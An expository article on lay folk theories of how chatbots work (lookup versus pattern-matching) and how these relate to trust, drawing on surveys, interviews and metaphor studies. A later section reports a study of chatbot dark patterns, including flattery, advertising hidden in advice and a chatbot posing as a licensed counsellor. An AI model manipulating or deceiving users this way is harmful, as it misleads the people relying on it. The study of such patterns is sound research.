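# How ordinary users and writers explain AI-generated text, and whether the "pattern matching" explanation changes their trust in it

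## How a language model produces text, and what counts as a folk explanation of it

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces new text piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to answer questions, draft letters and write stories. Most of these people have never read a technical account of the software, but many still have an explanation of how it works. Social scientists call such informal explanations folk theories. Some people believe that a chatbot finds a stored answer, as a database or search engine would (the lookup account). Others believe that AI writing is only a statistical recombination of patterns in the training text (the pattern-matching account).

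How much such explanations matter is an open question. Someone who believes that a chatbot only matches patterns might trust its writing less, feel less threatened by it, or think less of its abilities. The belief might also change nothing. Judging the explanations or their effects requires some idea of what the software does.

### Tokens and training

Language models read and produce text in tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Spaces and capitals matter, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can be three different tokens. Words in other languages tend to break into smaller pieces. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title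 of 12 words.

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. People usually call this next-word prediction, although "next-token prediction" would be more exact. The model computes these probabilities using a very large set of internal numbers, called parameters or weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens.

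Training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives a passage from the training data and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training software then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.44 for that token gives a penalty of 0.82, and a probability of 0.08 gives a penalty of 2.53. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the penalty smaller, and the process repeats across the training data. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and hears the right answer after each mistake.

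Predicting the next word well takes more than grammar. The textbook's examples include "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". A model that reliably gives high probability to the right continuation must have some arithmetic and some literary history encoded in its weights. The same process also teaches it unintended associations. If the training data mostly refers to professors as "he", the model will tend to do the same.

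After pretraining alone, a model continues the text it is given, which is often not what a user wants. When researchers asked an early OpenAI model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, which is a plausible next line in a list of exercises. Developers address this by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the same weights. They train the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses. They also collect pairs of responses that people or other models have ranked, and raise the probability of the preferred one. Finally, they set problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and reward the model for correct ones. This last kind of training doesn't teach the model to match existing text, so "next-word prediction" describes pretraining better than it describes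 the whole of training.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so no unchanged model remains underneath the polite assistant. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists the idea of a removable filter over a neutral core as a common misconception.

### Drawing one word at a time

Once training is over the weights stay fixed, and generating text becomes a loop: compute the probabilities, pick a token, add it to the text, compute again. The picking usually involves chance. *Large Language Models*, a draft chapter of the same textbook, illustrates it with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The network gives each word a raw score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

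probability of a word = e^(score ÷ T) ÷ (the sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all candidates)

T is the temperature, a setting that developers can change without retraining anything. The chapter's scores give these probabilities:

| Next word | Score | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
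| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Temperature changes the gaps between the words' scores but not their ranking. A low temperature widens the gaps, so the top-ranked word gets nearly all the probability, while a high one narrows them until the four words are almost equally likely.

At temperature 1, the software can pick a word by generating a random number between 0 and 1. A number up to 0.44 gives "all", 0.44 to 0.77 gives "the", 0.77 to 0.92 gives "your", and anything higher gives "that". If one run draws 0.31 and another draws 0.62, the first continues with "all" and the second with "the". The network then computes new probabilities for two different texts. After "all", the textbook's figures are 0.77 for "the" and 0.17 for "your", whereas after "the", a second "the" would be very unlikely. Because an early difference affects later words, two runs of the same prompt can end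 as quite different paragraphs. Two runs at temperature 1 agree on the first word only about one time in three (0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08² ≈ 0.33), compared with about nine times in ten at temperature 0.1.

Always taking the top word would remove this variation, but the resulting text is generic and tends to repeat itself. Drawing from the unaltered probabilities lets in too many odd words. Each is very unlikely, but a real vocabulary has so many of them that they turn up often enough to spoil sentences. A temperature somewhat below 1 is a common compromise. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, warns that the company's changes to its systems can also alter the output, even when the prompt and settings stay the same.

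Each answer is therefore one sample out of many that the model could have produced. Lin treats confusing the sample with the distribution it came from as a separate source of error. A user who gets three bland paragraphs has learned more about that prompt and those settings than about what the model can write.

### The model and the product

People usually use a language model through a product, and the company that runs the product has usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before whatever the user types. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude runs to thousands of tokens. In some products, the model also generates what OpenAI calls reasoning tokens before the visible answer, and the user does not see them as part of that answer.

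Many products also give the model tools. The model generates a short piece of text that specifies an action, such as a web search. Other software runs the search and adds the results to the text so far, and the model continues from there. A chatbot with web search therefore does look things up, but it still generates its answer token by token and can misstate a page it has just retrieved. Memory works similarly. Earlier messages in a conversation are part of the text the model continues, and the conversation does not change the model's weights. If a chatbot brings up something from last month, the product has stored a record outside the model and added it to the prompt.

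Because of these additions, a statement about "the AI" can easily be true of the model but false of the product, or the reverse. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that connected a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test, where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, refuses some political requests because of how its weights were fine-tuned, while the official app adds filters that interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Someone who runs the downloaded model avoids the app's filters but still gets refusals, unless further training or editing of the weights has removed them.

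### Folk theories and mental models

In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) used "folk" for theories that a social group shares and that people acquire from everyday experience or from one another, rather than from scientific literature and controlled experiments, as specialists do. He called them theories because they use abstractions that fit many similar cases, allow predictions and guide behaviour.

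Kempton interviewed Michigan residents about their thermostats. Some held what he called the feedback theory, in which the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off. Others held a valve theory, in which the dial controls how much heat flows. One man, whom Kempton calls Bill, compared the thermostat to the gas pedal of a car. The valve theory is wrong about the mechanism, since the furnace runs at a single speed, and it encourages people to turn the dial far up in a cold house. Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans held at least part of the valve theory, based on his more detailed interviews with 12 people and two other small studies. The estimate is rough because no national survey existed.

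The wrong theory turned out to be rather useful, because it correctly predicts that a lower setting at night saves fuel. One woman's husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, had decided that a lower setting saved nothing because the furnace would burn more fuel reheating the house. He was right about the mechanism but had no theory of how a warm house loses heat. An inaccurate theory of chatbots can be useful too. A user who wrongly imagines a database may still have the sensible habit of asking for one specific fact at a time.

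Bill believed that a high setting would warm the house faster, but he sometimes avoided it because he felt it was sinful, so his theory alone did not determine what he did. He also called himself ignorant about thermostats but gave a complete account of how they work. Interviews can produce the theories they record, and a correct explanation may not last. Under questioning, Bill arrived at a partial feedback theory, but seven months later he told Kempton he had forgotten it: "I didn't have the feedback theory until your questioning forced it upon me."

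Social media researchers took up the idea of folk theories when companies began to choose which posts each user saw without saying how. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016) describes ten folk theories of Facebook's News Feed, collected from interviews with 40 users. Some users thought the feed favoured the friends they interacted with most, some thought it picked posts at random, and some imagined a powerful and unknowable observer, which the researchers labelled the Eye of Providence. The news site Quartz reported in *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious* that users drew on only two of the ten theories when asked how they would gain control of their feeds, and that eight of the 40 could think of no way to do it.

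DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 and found that they built their theories from personal observation, friends' advice and news articles. A student who had moved from India to the United States came to believe that hashtags decided who saw a photo on Instagram. The student used more hashtags and reported more attention from friends at home, for whom the photos were meant, so the theory was useful whether or not it was right. About 61% of the participants were willing to revise their theories when the interviewer introduced new factors, while about 29% defended theirs or made the new factors fit them. The sample is too small and young for these percentages to tell us much about the wider public, but they suggest that folk theories differ in how firmly people hold them.

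A mental model is similar to a folk theory. DeVito and colleagues describe a mental model as a functional blueprint of how a user thinks a system works, and folk theories as less formal, less mechanistic and broader. In the psychologist Donald Norman's account, as summarised in *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020), people form mental models by using a system and keep adjusting them until they get workable results, without ever making them technically accurate. According to *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), a mental model should capture the behaviour that the user cares about. It does not have to describe how the system works internally. A person who has noticed that a chatbot does better when given an example has part of a mental model. "It's just matching patterns" is a folk theory, and someone can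 hold it without being able to predict much about the next answer. Researchers often use the two terms for much the same thing, though.

Lin applies the term to language models with one change. He uses "folk" to describe the kind of explanation, whatever the training of the person who gives it. A researcher can hold a folk theory alongside a technical account, as when a computer scientist casually dismisses chatbots as autocomplete. Folk theories also affect how people use these systems. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), reviewing earlier work on chatbots, reports that users' mental models are often technically inaccurate but are still their starting point for working out how to use them.

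Folk theories are hard to observe directly, so interviewers ask people to explain, draw diagrams or sort cards. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) asked for metaphors instead. In the first of three studies, this let them examine how 3,375 people understood Facebook's News Feed and Twitter. Metaphors make large samples possible, but researchers have to guess at some of what each person meant.

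### Trust, reliance, threat and respect

Discussions of how people feel about AI often treat several distinct attitudes as one. Trust is a stated belief that a system or text is dependable. Reliance is the behaviour of adopting the system's output. Perceived threat is the belief that AI endangers something, such as a person's livelihood, their status or sense of what is distinctively human, or humanity as a whole. Respect for capability is how able a person judges AI to be, whether or not they like or fear it.

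Ines, a hypothetical translator, works between Portuguese and English. She thinks chatbots translate extremely well, better than most of the colleagues she trained with, so she expects to lose work to them. She does not trust them on facts, because she once caught an invented court ruling in an otherwise elegant paragraph. Yet on a Friday evening with a deadline, she pastes in a contract, reads the result quickly and sends it off, relying on a system she would tell any interviewer she distrusts.

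Her brother Rui thinks chatbots are toys, doesn't fear them, and copies their medication advice without checking it. Asking both of them whether they were "positive about AI" would miss nearly everything of interest, as would measuring Ines's trust and reporting it as reliance.

Trust is also trust in something specific. A person may trust a chatbot's grammar but not its dates, or trust its answers but distrust how the company handles their messages.

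### From an explanation to a judgement of a text

The idea that explanations of AI affect how people receive its writing involves a chain of steps:

explanation held → capability attributed → trust or threat felt → text judged

An editor who believes that a chatbot recombines patterns may infer that it can imitate a style but cannot check a date. She then distrusts the facts it gives, and perhaps feels that her job is safe. When she learns that AI wrote an article, she rates it lower.

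Any of these steps can fail. Another reader may start from the same explanation, reason that patterns drawn from so much human writing must contain nearly everything, and so respect the model more and possibly fear it more. A third may distrust chatbots in general and still enjoy a particular story. As with Bill and his thermostat, people can believe one thing and, for unrelated reasons, do another. The feeling may also come before the explanation, as when a novelist who feels threatened takes up the pattern-matching account because it is comforting. A survey that finds the feeling and the explanation together cannot show which came first. An experiment that gives the explanation to randomly chosen people and withholds it from others can at least show what effect the explanation has.

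Few studies follow the whole chain, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one step for evidence about all of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, come close to directly testing how explanation relates to trust. They had 21 people go through the steps of booking a New York hotel with ChatGPT, which used an extension from the travel company Expedia, and with Gemini, which used Google's own hotel service. Participants then drew where their information went. Their pictures of the ChatGPT system were simpler and more consistent, and they trusted it more. The researchers attribute the trust to the simpler picture, which is plausible, but interviews with 21 people cannot exclude other causes, such as existing opinions of Google. Participants were also judging what would happen to their personal details, and someone can trust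 a chatbot with those while doubting what it writes.

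## What Americans chose when asked how a chatbot answers

A survey can show how common each explanation is, which interviews with 20 or 30 people cannot. In the most useful survey so far, the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the firm Tavern Research questioned 2,301 American adults in August 2025. They weighted the answers to represent the adult population, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. The Institute wrote mainly about attitudes to AI but released the full dataset. The education researcher Mishra (2026) used it to study beliefs about how chatbots work in *How do people think AI works?*

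Given four options for what chatbots are for, 86% of respondents correctly picked writing and answering questions with text. The rest chose playing video games, controlling robots or managing spreadsheets. Respondents disagreed much more about how chatbots answer questions.

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when you ask a chatbot something? | It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
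| | It guesses the next words from patterns it learned | 28% |
| | It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | A human in the background writes each answer | 6% |
| How did it learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text from books, websites and articles | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules for how to write | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What does it mean for AI to "hallucinate"? | It makes things up | 51% |
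| | It creates images in its mind | 21% |
| | Too many questions overwhelm it | 18% |

On the first question, only 28% of Americans surveyed in 2025 chose the answer Mishra marks as correct, "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". The most common choice, at 45%, was "looking up the exact answer in a database", and another 21% chose the script. Two-thirds of respondents therefore picked an explanation in which the answer exists before anyone asks the question.

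More respondents were right about how chatbots learn (39%) than about how they answer (28%), so at least 11% must have been right about learning but wrong about answering. This fits with the popularity of the database explanation, because someone can believe that a chatbot has read millions of pages and stored them all for later.

### Users, age and education

Regular users of AI did no better than anyone else on the first question. Among them, 27% chose next-word guessing and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. About 30% of respondents, or roughly 690 people, used chatbots at least sometimes. If the weighting affects this group as it does the full sample, its margin of error is between five and six points, so users could have a small advantage that the survey didn't detect, but a large one is unlikely.

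This result is understandable, because users can't tell from the wording of an answer whether the software found it or generated it. Asking the same question again would often produce different wording, which suggests that no stored answer exists, but people who ask each question only once don't see this.

Frequent users and college graduates did better on the question about learning. Older people tended to think that programmers had written rules, while members of Generation Z were the most likely to choose the answer about huge amounts of text. College graduates and white-collar workers were also more likely to know what "hallucinate" means. Mishra gives no figures for these differences, so their size is unclear. The belief that a human writes the answers was about equally common across demographic groups.

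Slightly more non-users than users (52% against 49%) knew what "hallucinate" meant, which surprised Mishra. With groups of this size, a three-point gap could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing an answer and believing it

The four shares for the first question add up to 100%, so they include no "don't know" answers. Even respondents who had never thought about the matter had to be counted under one of the four answers, and 42% of the sample had never used a chatbot. Kempton's thermostat interviews showed that questioning people can lead them to form a theory they didn't have before. Multiple-choice questions make this even easier, because the pollster supplies the theory.

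If people with no idea ruled out the human writer and guessed evenly among the other three answers, as many as 63% of respondents could have been guessing. Each answer would have received 21% from guesses, which would account for everyone who chose the script. Only 7% would then have really believed in next-word guessing, and 24% in a database. The database's 17-point lead would remain, because even guesses add the same amount to both answers. But people may not guess evenly. Those with no settled view of chatbots might favour the database because the idea is familiar from search engines.

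Two surveys from Germany suggest that many people have no settled view. For *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2024) surveyed 1,028 adults in March 2022 and another 1,013 in mid-2023, using quotas to match the population's age, gender and education. Respondents read a short definition of AI-written text, then rated how likely each explanation was on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "for certain", instead of choosing one.

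The second survey, run after ChatGPT's release, added the statement that AI calculates the word most likely to come next. Respondents thought this was about as likely to be true as most of the alternatives, including that AI reassembles existing words and texts. They found only the statement that AI writes independently clearly less likely. A large share answered "perhaps" to every statement, and very few chose either end of the scale. On a separate test of 15 true-or-false statements about AI writing, which also offered "don't know", 12% of respondents got nothing right.

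The German results do not contradict the American ones, since the German survey took place two years earlier and only 40% of its respondents had used ChatGPT. But they show that people can find several explanations plausible at once. A German who rated both next-word calculation and reassembly as "rather likely" could have chosen only one of them in the American survey. Well over 28% of Americans may therefore find next-word prediction plausible, though far fewer than 28% may firmly believe it.

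Another way to avoid suggesting answers is to let people write their own. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like" with the best metaphor for how AI works. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they collected nearly 12,000 usable answers from paid members of an online panel whose make-up closely matched that of the US population. The researchers sorted the answers into 20 main groups, first with a clustering program and then by hand.

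The largest groups compared AI to a tool or a brain, at 10% each. Another 9% compared it to a search engine, and 5% to a library or encyclopedia. One participant wrote that it was as "if google pretended to be a human". The group closest to the pattern-matching explanation, at 3%, compared AI to a synthesizer, which combines existing elements into something new. At least one participant described a computer that predicts the next word without understanding anything, but too few gave this answer to form a group.

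Lookup metaphors made up about 14% of the answers, far below the Searchlight survey's 45%. Part of the gap comes from the questions. Cheng and colleagues asked about AI in general, told participants that accuracy didn't matter, and got many answers about what dealing with AI is like, which compared it to a friend, a child or a genie. Some of the people who called AI an assistant would presumably have chosen the database if asked how the assistant finds its answers. Still, the comparison suggests that many more people will accept the lookup account than will volunteer it. The lookup account was more common than recombination in both surveys, so that ranking is more reliable than either percentage.

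The shares of search-engine and synthesizer metaphors both fell over the study period, while comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common. By mid-2024, Americans seem to have been moving away from these two mechanical explanations and towards describing AI as a kind of person.

### When a chatbot does look things up

The survey's scoring also has problems. The database answer is wrong, because a chatbot generates its reply even when it searches the web. But that answer is the only one of the four options that mentions retrieval, so someone who had watched ChatGPT search the web and list the sites it consulted might reasonably have picked it.

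The answer marked correct is incomplete too, because it leaves out search tools and fine-tuning. The word "guessing" may also have put off people who knew a fair amount, since it can suggest that the software picks words blindly. The option also lacks the word "only", so someone can agree that a chatbot predicts words from learned patterns and still think that doing this well requires something like reasoning. The 28% therefore includes people who would reject the dismissive claim that a chatbot only matches patterns.

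Two of the wrong answers about learning are also partly true. Programmers did write rules for earlier systems, and Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle note that news organisations such as the Associated Press were early users of rule-based software to automate reports. People also write some of the answers used in fine-tuning, so respondents who chose typed-in answers mistook this later, much smaller stage of training for the whole.

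The way people use chatbots may encourage the belief that chatbots look up their answers. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% used AI chatbots, including 66% of adults under 30 but only 23% of those aged 65 and over. In August 2024, when the question was slightly different, 33% had ever used one. Detailed results (Pew Research Center, 2026) show that 86% of chatbot users searched for information with them, more than used them for any other purpose listed. Of all adults, 60% also read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Many people now get information from a language model where they once got it from a search engine. Lin notes that studies of users have also found that people confuse generating text with searching for it.

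Pew also asked respondents, in an open question, to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29% in the detailed results. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) lists the next groups as robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI and language models (6%). Only 3% named search engines. These answers show what people count as AI but not how they think it works, since a person who first thinks of ChatGPT may imagine a database inside it.

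Pew's published questions did not cover how chatbots produce answers, so there is no direct 2026 update to the Searchlight figures. The share of adults who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026. Some of what they heard may have included next-word prediction, which is a reason to expect some change in their answers. Increased use alone is a weaker reason, because regular users in 2025 chose the database answer as often as everyone else.

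### Knowing the word "hallucination" and knowing that chatbots make things up

The third question tested whether people knew the technical term "hallucination". Mishra concludes from it that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up, but a person can know that chatbots invent facts without knowing the term. Someone who hasn't seen the word used this way might reasonably guess that it has to do with images in the mind.

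More Americans agree that AI can give wrong answers than say they know what "hallucinate" means when applied to AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey that asked a nationally representative sample of 2,519 adults whether they agreed with a series of statements. Only 47% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate" or make things up, and 40% said they knew what the term meant. But 66% agreed that AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question, and 74% agreed that even a definitive answer might be wrong. More than half (53%) had seen AI give them a wrong answer that sounded real.

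People tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them, which could inflate these figures. But that tendency would not inflate the 68% who disagreed with the false statement that AI connected to the internet will never make things up. Fewer than 9% agreed with it. So considerably more people knew in late 2025 that chatbots can be wrong than the Searchlight question suggests. Before respondents answered, Eom and colleagues gave them a short description of generative AI, which mentioned that it learns "patterns and structures from existing data". The description did not warn of errors, but it gave everyone a brief version of the pattern-matching account.

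### Whether the lookup account leads to trust

Mishra's main worry is that people who believe a chatbot looks up verified facts are likely to trust its answers too much. This is plausible, and the phrase "the exact answer" does suggest reliability. But Mishra infers it from the popularity of the database explanation, without comparing the trust of people who chose it with that of people who chose something else, and the survey's figures on mechanism show only which explanations people hold.

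Other polls are evidence against a strong version of the worry. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 21% of Americans thought they could trust information generated by AI most or almost all of the time, while 76% said only some of the time or hardly ever. The results had barely changed since April 2025, so they probably describe opinion at the time of the Searchlight survey too. Even if all of that 21% believed that chatbots look up answers in a database, they would make up less than half of the 45% who chose that explanation. This is a rough calculation because the two polls questioned different people, but it suggests that many people who believe in the database are still wary of its answers. People can imagine a database with mistakes in it, just as they know that a search engine can lead them to a bad page.

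Trust can be low overall and still differ between the groups. For example, 30% of people who think a chatbot looks up answers in a database might trust AI most of the time, compared with 10% of those who think it guesses the next word. Testing for such a difference requires answers to both questions from the same people.

Cheng and colleagues asked each participant for a metaphor for AI and then asked about trust. Age, gender, race and frequency of AI use accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. The metaphors accounted for another 3%, and scores for how warm, competent and human-like each metaphor made AI seem accounted for a further 6%. In the analysis without those scores, people who compared AI to a library, an assistant, a friend or a teacher trusted it more. This gives Mishra's inference some support, though the study cannot show whether the metaphors influenced trust or the reverse.

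The search engine was the more common of the two lookup metaphors, but the researchers do not list it among those that stood out for higher trust. They found that it made AI seem competent but not very warm, while the library metaphor scored well on both competence and warmth. If people think a chatbot looks up its answers, whether they trust it may depend on where they imagine it looks.

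## How users explain chatbots in their own words

Someone who tells a pollster that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database might be picturing Google, an encyclopedia or the files of the company that made it. A multiple-choice question can't show which, so researchers who want to know what people imagine have to let them answer in their own words.

Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to study how laypeople make sense of chatbots such as ChatGPT when they can't see how the software works. The participants' folk theories covered three areas: where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it produces an answer, what characteristics it has, and what users expect from it. The survey questions about mechanism that Mishra analysed cover only the first area. But someone may trust an answer because they believe that chatbots are impartial, or that they will admit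 when they don't know, without having any mechanism in mind.

### Where the theories come from

Li and colleagues found that users built their theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use of chatbots, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects.

Technical terms can mislead people because the words in them also have everyday meanings. People learn from their conversations, so a user who hears "machine learning" might well wrongly conclude that a chatbot learns from each of its own. The term can also correct the mistaken belief that someone wrote the chatbot's rules by hand.

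People learn more about what a chatbot can do from using it than about how it works. A user who gets last night's football score may decide that chatbots look everything up, while another who gets last year's fixtures may decide that they can't look anything up. The same product could give both answers, depending on whether it searched the web.

When people compare a chatbot to something familiar, they apply what they know about that thing to the chatbot, whether or not it fits. In the metaphor study by Cheng and colleagues, one American compared AI to "a librarian that can recite information about every book on the shelves". The comparison conveys how many subjects a language model can write about. It also implies that the model keeps full copies of its training texts to recite from, when it can reproduce only some passages word for word.

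How users interpret technical terms may matter more for chatbots than for the social media feeds that DeVito and colleagues studied, because companies, journalists and critics have all used so many of these terms in public.

Li and colleagues conclude that folk theories shape the strategies people use with chatbots. A user who imagines a search engine might type keywords, while one who imagines an assistant might explain the background first. But it is hard to tell from a focus group whether the theory or the habit came first, because participants describe both at once. They also hear one another, so the whole group can adopt one person's vivid comparison. Focus groups are therefore better for learning how people form theories than for counting how many people hold each one.

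### Reading, thinking and links

For *Where Information Comes From*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, interviewed adults in the United States and India who used a chatbot at least once a week and kept up with current events. Interviewees shared their screens, thought aloud while using a chatbot of their choice, and talked through some of their old conversations. CNTI chose them for variety, so the interviews show a range of behaviour but not how common each behaviour is.

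Many interviewees talked about what a chatbot "knows", "understands" or "thinks". For some this was clearly shorthand, but for others it seemed to add to their confusion. Interviewees often assumed that a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, so they treated links as proof that an answer was accurate. They usually opened the list of sources or hovered over the links, judged the answer by the names of the sites, and checked nothing else. One American felt no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

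Many of the Indian interviewees saw chatbots as neutral aggregators. One described them as "nothing but a library" that picks up information people have stored. Another used Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web and cites its sources, to avoid "one-sided opinions" from officials and news channels. An American interviewee said that chatbots "don't have an opinion". These people valued impartiality. Mishra worried that the lookup account would make people trust chatbots to be accurate, but it can also make them trust chatbots to be fair. An answer can be unfair even when every fact in it is correct, if it leaves out other facts that matter.

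In these interviews, people described chatbots as looking things up and also as reading and thinking, and the two descriptions supported each other. A chatbot can misstate a page it has just retrieved, but someone who believes it reads pages as a careful person would would expect this to happen only rarely. Only one interviewee, an American, asked how a chatbot weighs its sources. They wanted to know "what percentage" came from each, and suggested a 50/50 split between Fox News and CNN. They were more sceptical than the others, but still assumed that a chatbot mixes its sources in proportions it could report and adjust.

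Interviewees mostly checked answers when the stakes were high or when an answer contradicted what they already believed. Mistakes that fit a person's beliefs would not prompt the second kind of check. Interviewees most often checked by asking another chatbot. Some told the chatbot to use only "verified" or "evidence-based" references, but they still relied on it to report those references correctly.

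These habits show how people rely on chatbots, and a folk theory of how chatbots work is only one possible cause. Someone who knows that a chatbot can misquote a page may still not open the page, because following links takes time.

Well over half of the interviewees had received inaccurate information at least once, but they kept using chatbots. They corrected the chatbot and tried again, though they did not show the same patience with news articles. *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar tolerance among 220 British and American users who had received misleading answers from ChatGPT. Afterwards, 54% continued to use it, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. However, both studies recruited current or recent users, so they missed people who had given up on chatbots long before.

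CNTI's researchers contrast the interviewees' language with their own explanation, which is that chatbots answer from "patterns and algorithms" and "not based on reasoning". They present this as a technical fact, but experts disagree about whether a model that has learned patterns from text can use them to reason. The word "algorithms" doesn't distinguish chatbots from other software, since databases run on algorithms too. CNTI's explanation is as informal as the ones its researchers collected, and it is also a folk theory in Lin's sense of the term. The practical warning about links doesn't depend on it, because users need only know that a chatbot can misreport a page it has retrieved.

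### Whether a chatbot means to persuade

Other users wonder about a chatbot's motives. This question came up in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of "dark patterns", which are designs that mislead or pressure users. A website might hide an opt-out, while a chatbot might flatter users or place advertising within what looks like ordinary advice.

The researchers interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 who had used language models at least five times in the previous month. For each of 11 situations, participants read two answers to the same request, one with a dark pattern and one without, and said whether either felt manipulative or deceptive. Almost all (31 of 34) noticed when a chatbot recommended products in reply to a question about bedroom lighting, but only half noticed exaggerated praise.

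Some participants thought the system was trying to persuade them with its manipulative answers, while others insisted that it was only predicting text. A third group accepted that the model had no inner states but still described its answers in ways that implied care, desire or disappointment. Their responses show that someone can give the statistical explanation when asked and still react to a chatbot as if it were a person. Shi and colleagues do not say how many participants were in each group.

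Shi and colleagues argue that these explanations affect how easily a chatbot can influence people. In their view, users who attribute persuasive intent to it may become less guarded, because they trust it or empathise with it as they would with a human. Users who deny that it has any kind of mind may resist its influence, but may also miss subtle manipulation.

The first part of this argument doesn't fit well with the study's own interviews, in which participants who saw a manipulative motive often reacted with distrust or anger. The kind of motive probably matters more than whether people see one at all. People have a reason to relax if they think a chatbot cares about them, but a reason to be careful if they think it wants to sell them something.

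The second part is more plausible, because you have little reason to look for persuasion if nobody is trying to persuade you. One participant, who rated her own understanding of AI at two out of five, described a possibly biased suggestion as "objective fact" with "no room for deception or manipulation". Her view resembles the idea of the chatbot as a neutral library.

But people can deny that a model has motives and still suspect the company behind it. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. Some people Wang and colleagues interviewed about hotel bookings also saw the chatbot as a representative of its parent company. A user who says a chatbot only predicts text may therefore be just as alert to advertising as one who thinks it has intentions.

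Shi and colleagues did not compare how often each group spotted the dark patterns, which would have tested their argument. Self-rated understanding of AI had no clear relationship with spotting them, but 34 people are too few to rule one out, and self-ratings measure knowledge poorly. The interviewers' questions may also have encouraged participants to think about motives, since it is hard to discuss whether an answer is manipulative without considering who might be behind it.

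### Metaphors, trust and adoption

Cheng and colleagues collected metaphors for AI from nearly 12,000 Americans, which allows a much larger comparison of people's descriptions of AI with their attitudes. Besides tools, brains and search engines, participants described AI as an assistant or a robot (8% each), a computer (7%), or a genie, a mirror or a child (4% each). A few comparisons were quite close to how developers train language models. One participant likened AI to a dog that learns tricks when "you show it how to do something and reward it", which fairly describes some fine-tuning. Another compared it to an echo chamber that mostly repeats what people have told it and what it has read.

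The researchers measured trust with three questions and willingness to adopt AI with five. They also used software to score how human-like, warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem. For human-likeness, they used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so the teacher metaphor counts as human-like. For warmth and competence, the software compared each metaphor with lists of words that earlier researchers had linked to those qualities.

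People whose metaphors scored higher for warmth and competence trusted AI more and were more willing to use it. Each score predicted trust about as strongly as how often people used AI. Even among people with similar scores, those who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more and were more willing to use it. Those who compared it to a thief trusted it less and were less willing to use it, though only 57 people chose that metaphor. People who chose the brain metaphor also described AI as capable of human-level thinking.

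The metaphors and scores were modestly linked to willingness to adopt AI. Demographics and frequency of use accounted for 10% of the variation, the metaphors for another 2%, and the scores for a further 5%.

The scores for individual metaphors are also rough. The software gave a low competence score to the description of AI as a computer that predicts the next word without understanding, which is reasonable, but it also rated that description as slightly warm, which is odd. It rated one participant's comment, "It grinds my gears", as warm too.

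A bigger problem is that many metaphors express an attitude to AI as much as they explain it. Someone who compares AI to a wise old friend is already expressing trust, so it isn't surprising that they also report trusting it when asked. Participants also gave their metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so calling AI a thief may have made some of them answer more negatively.

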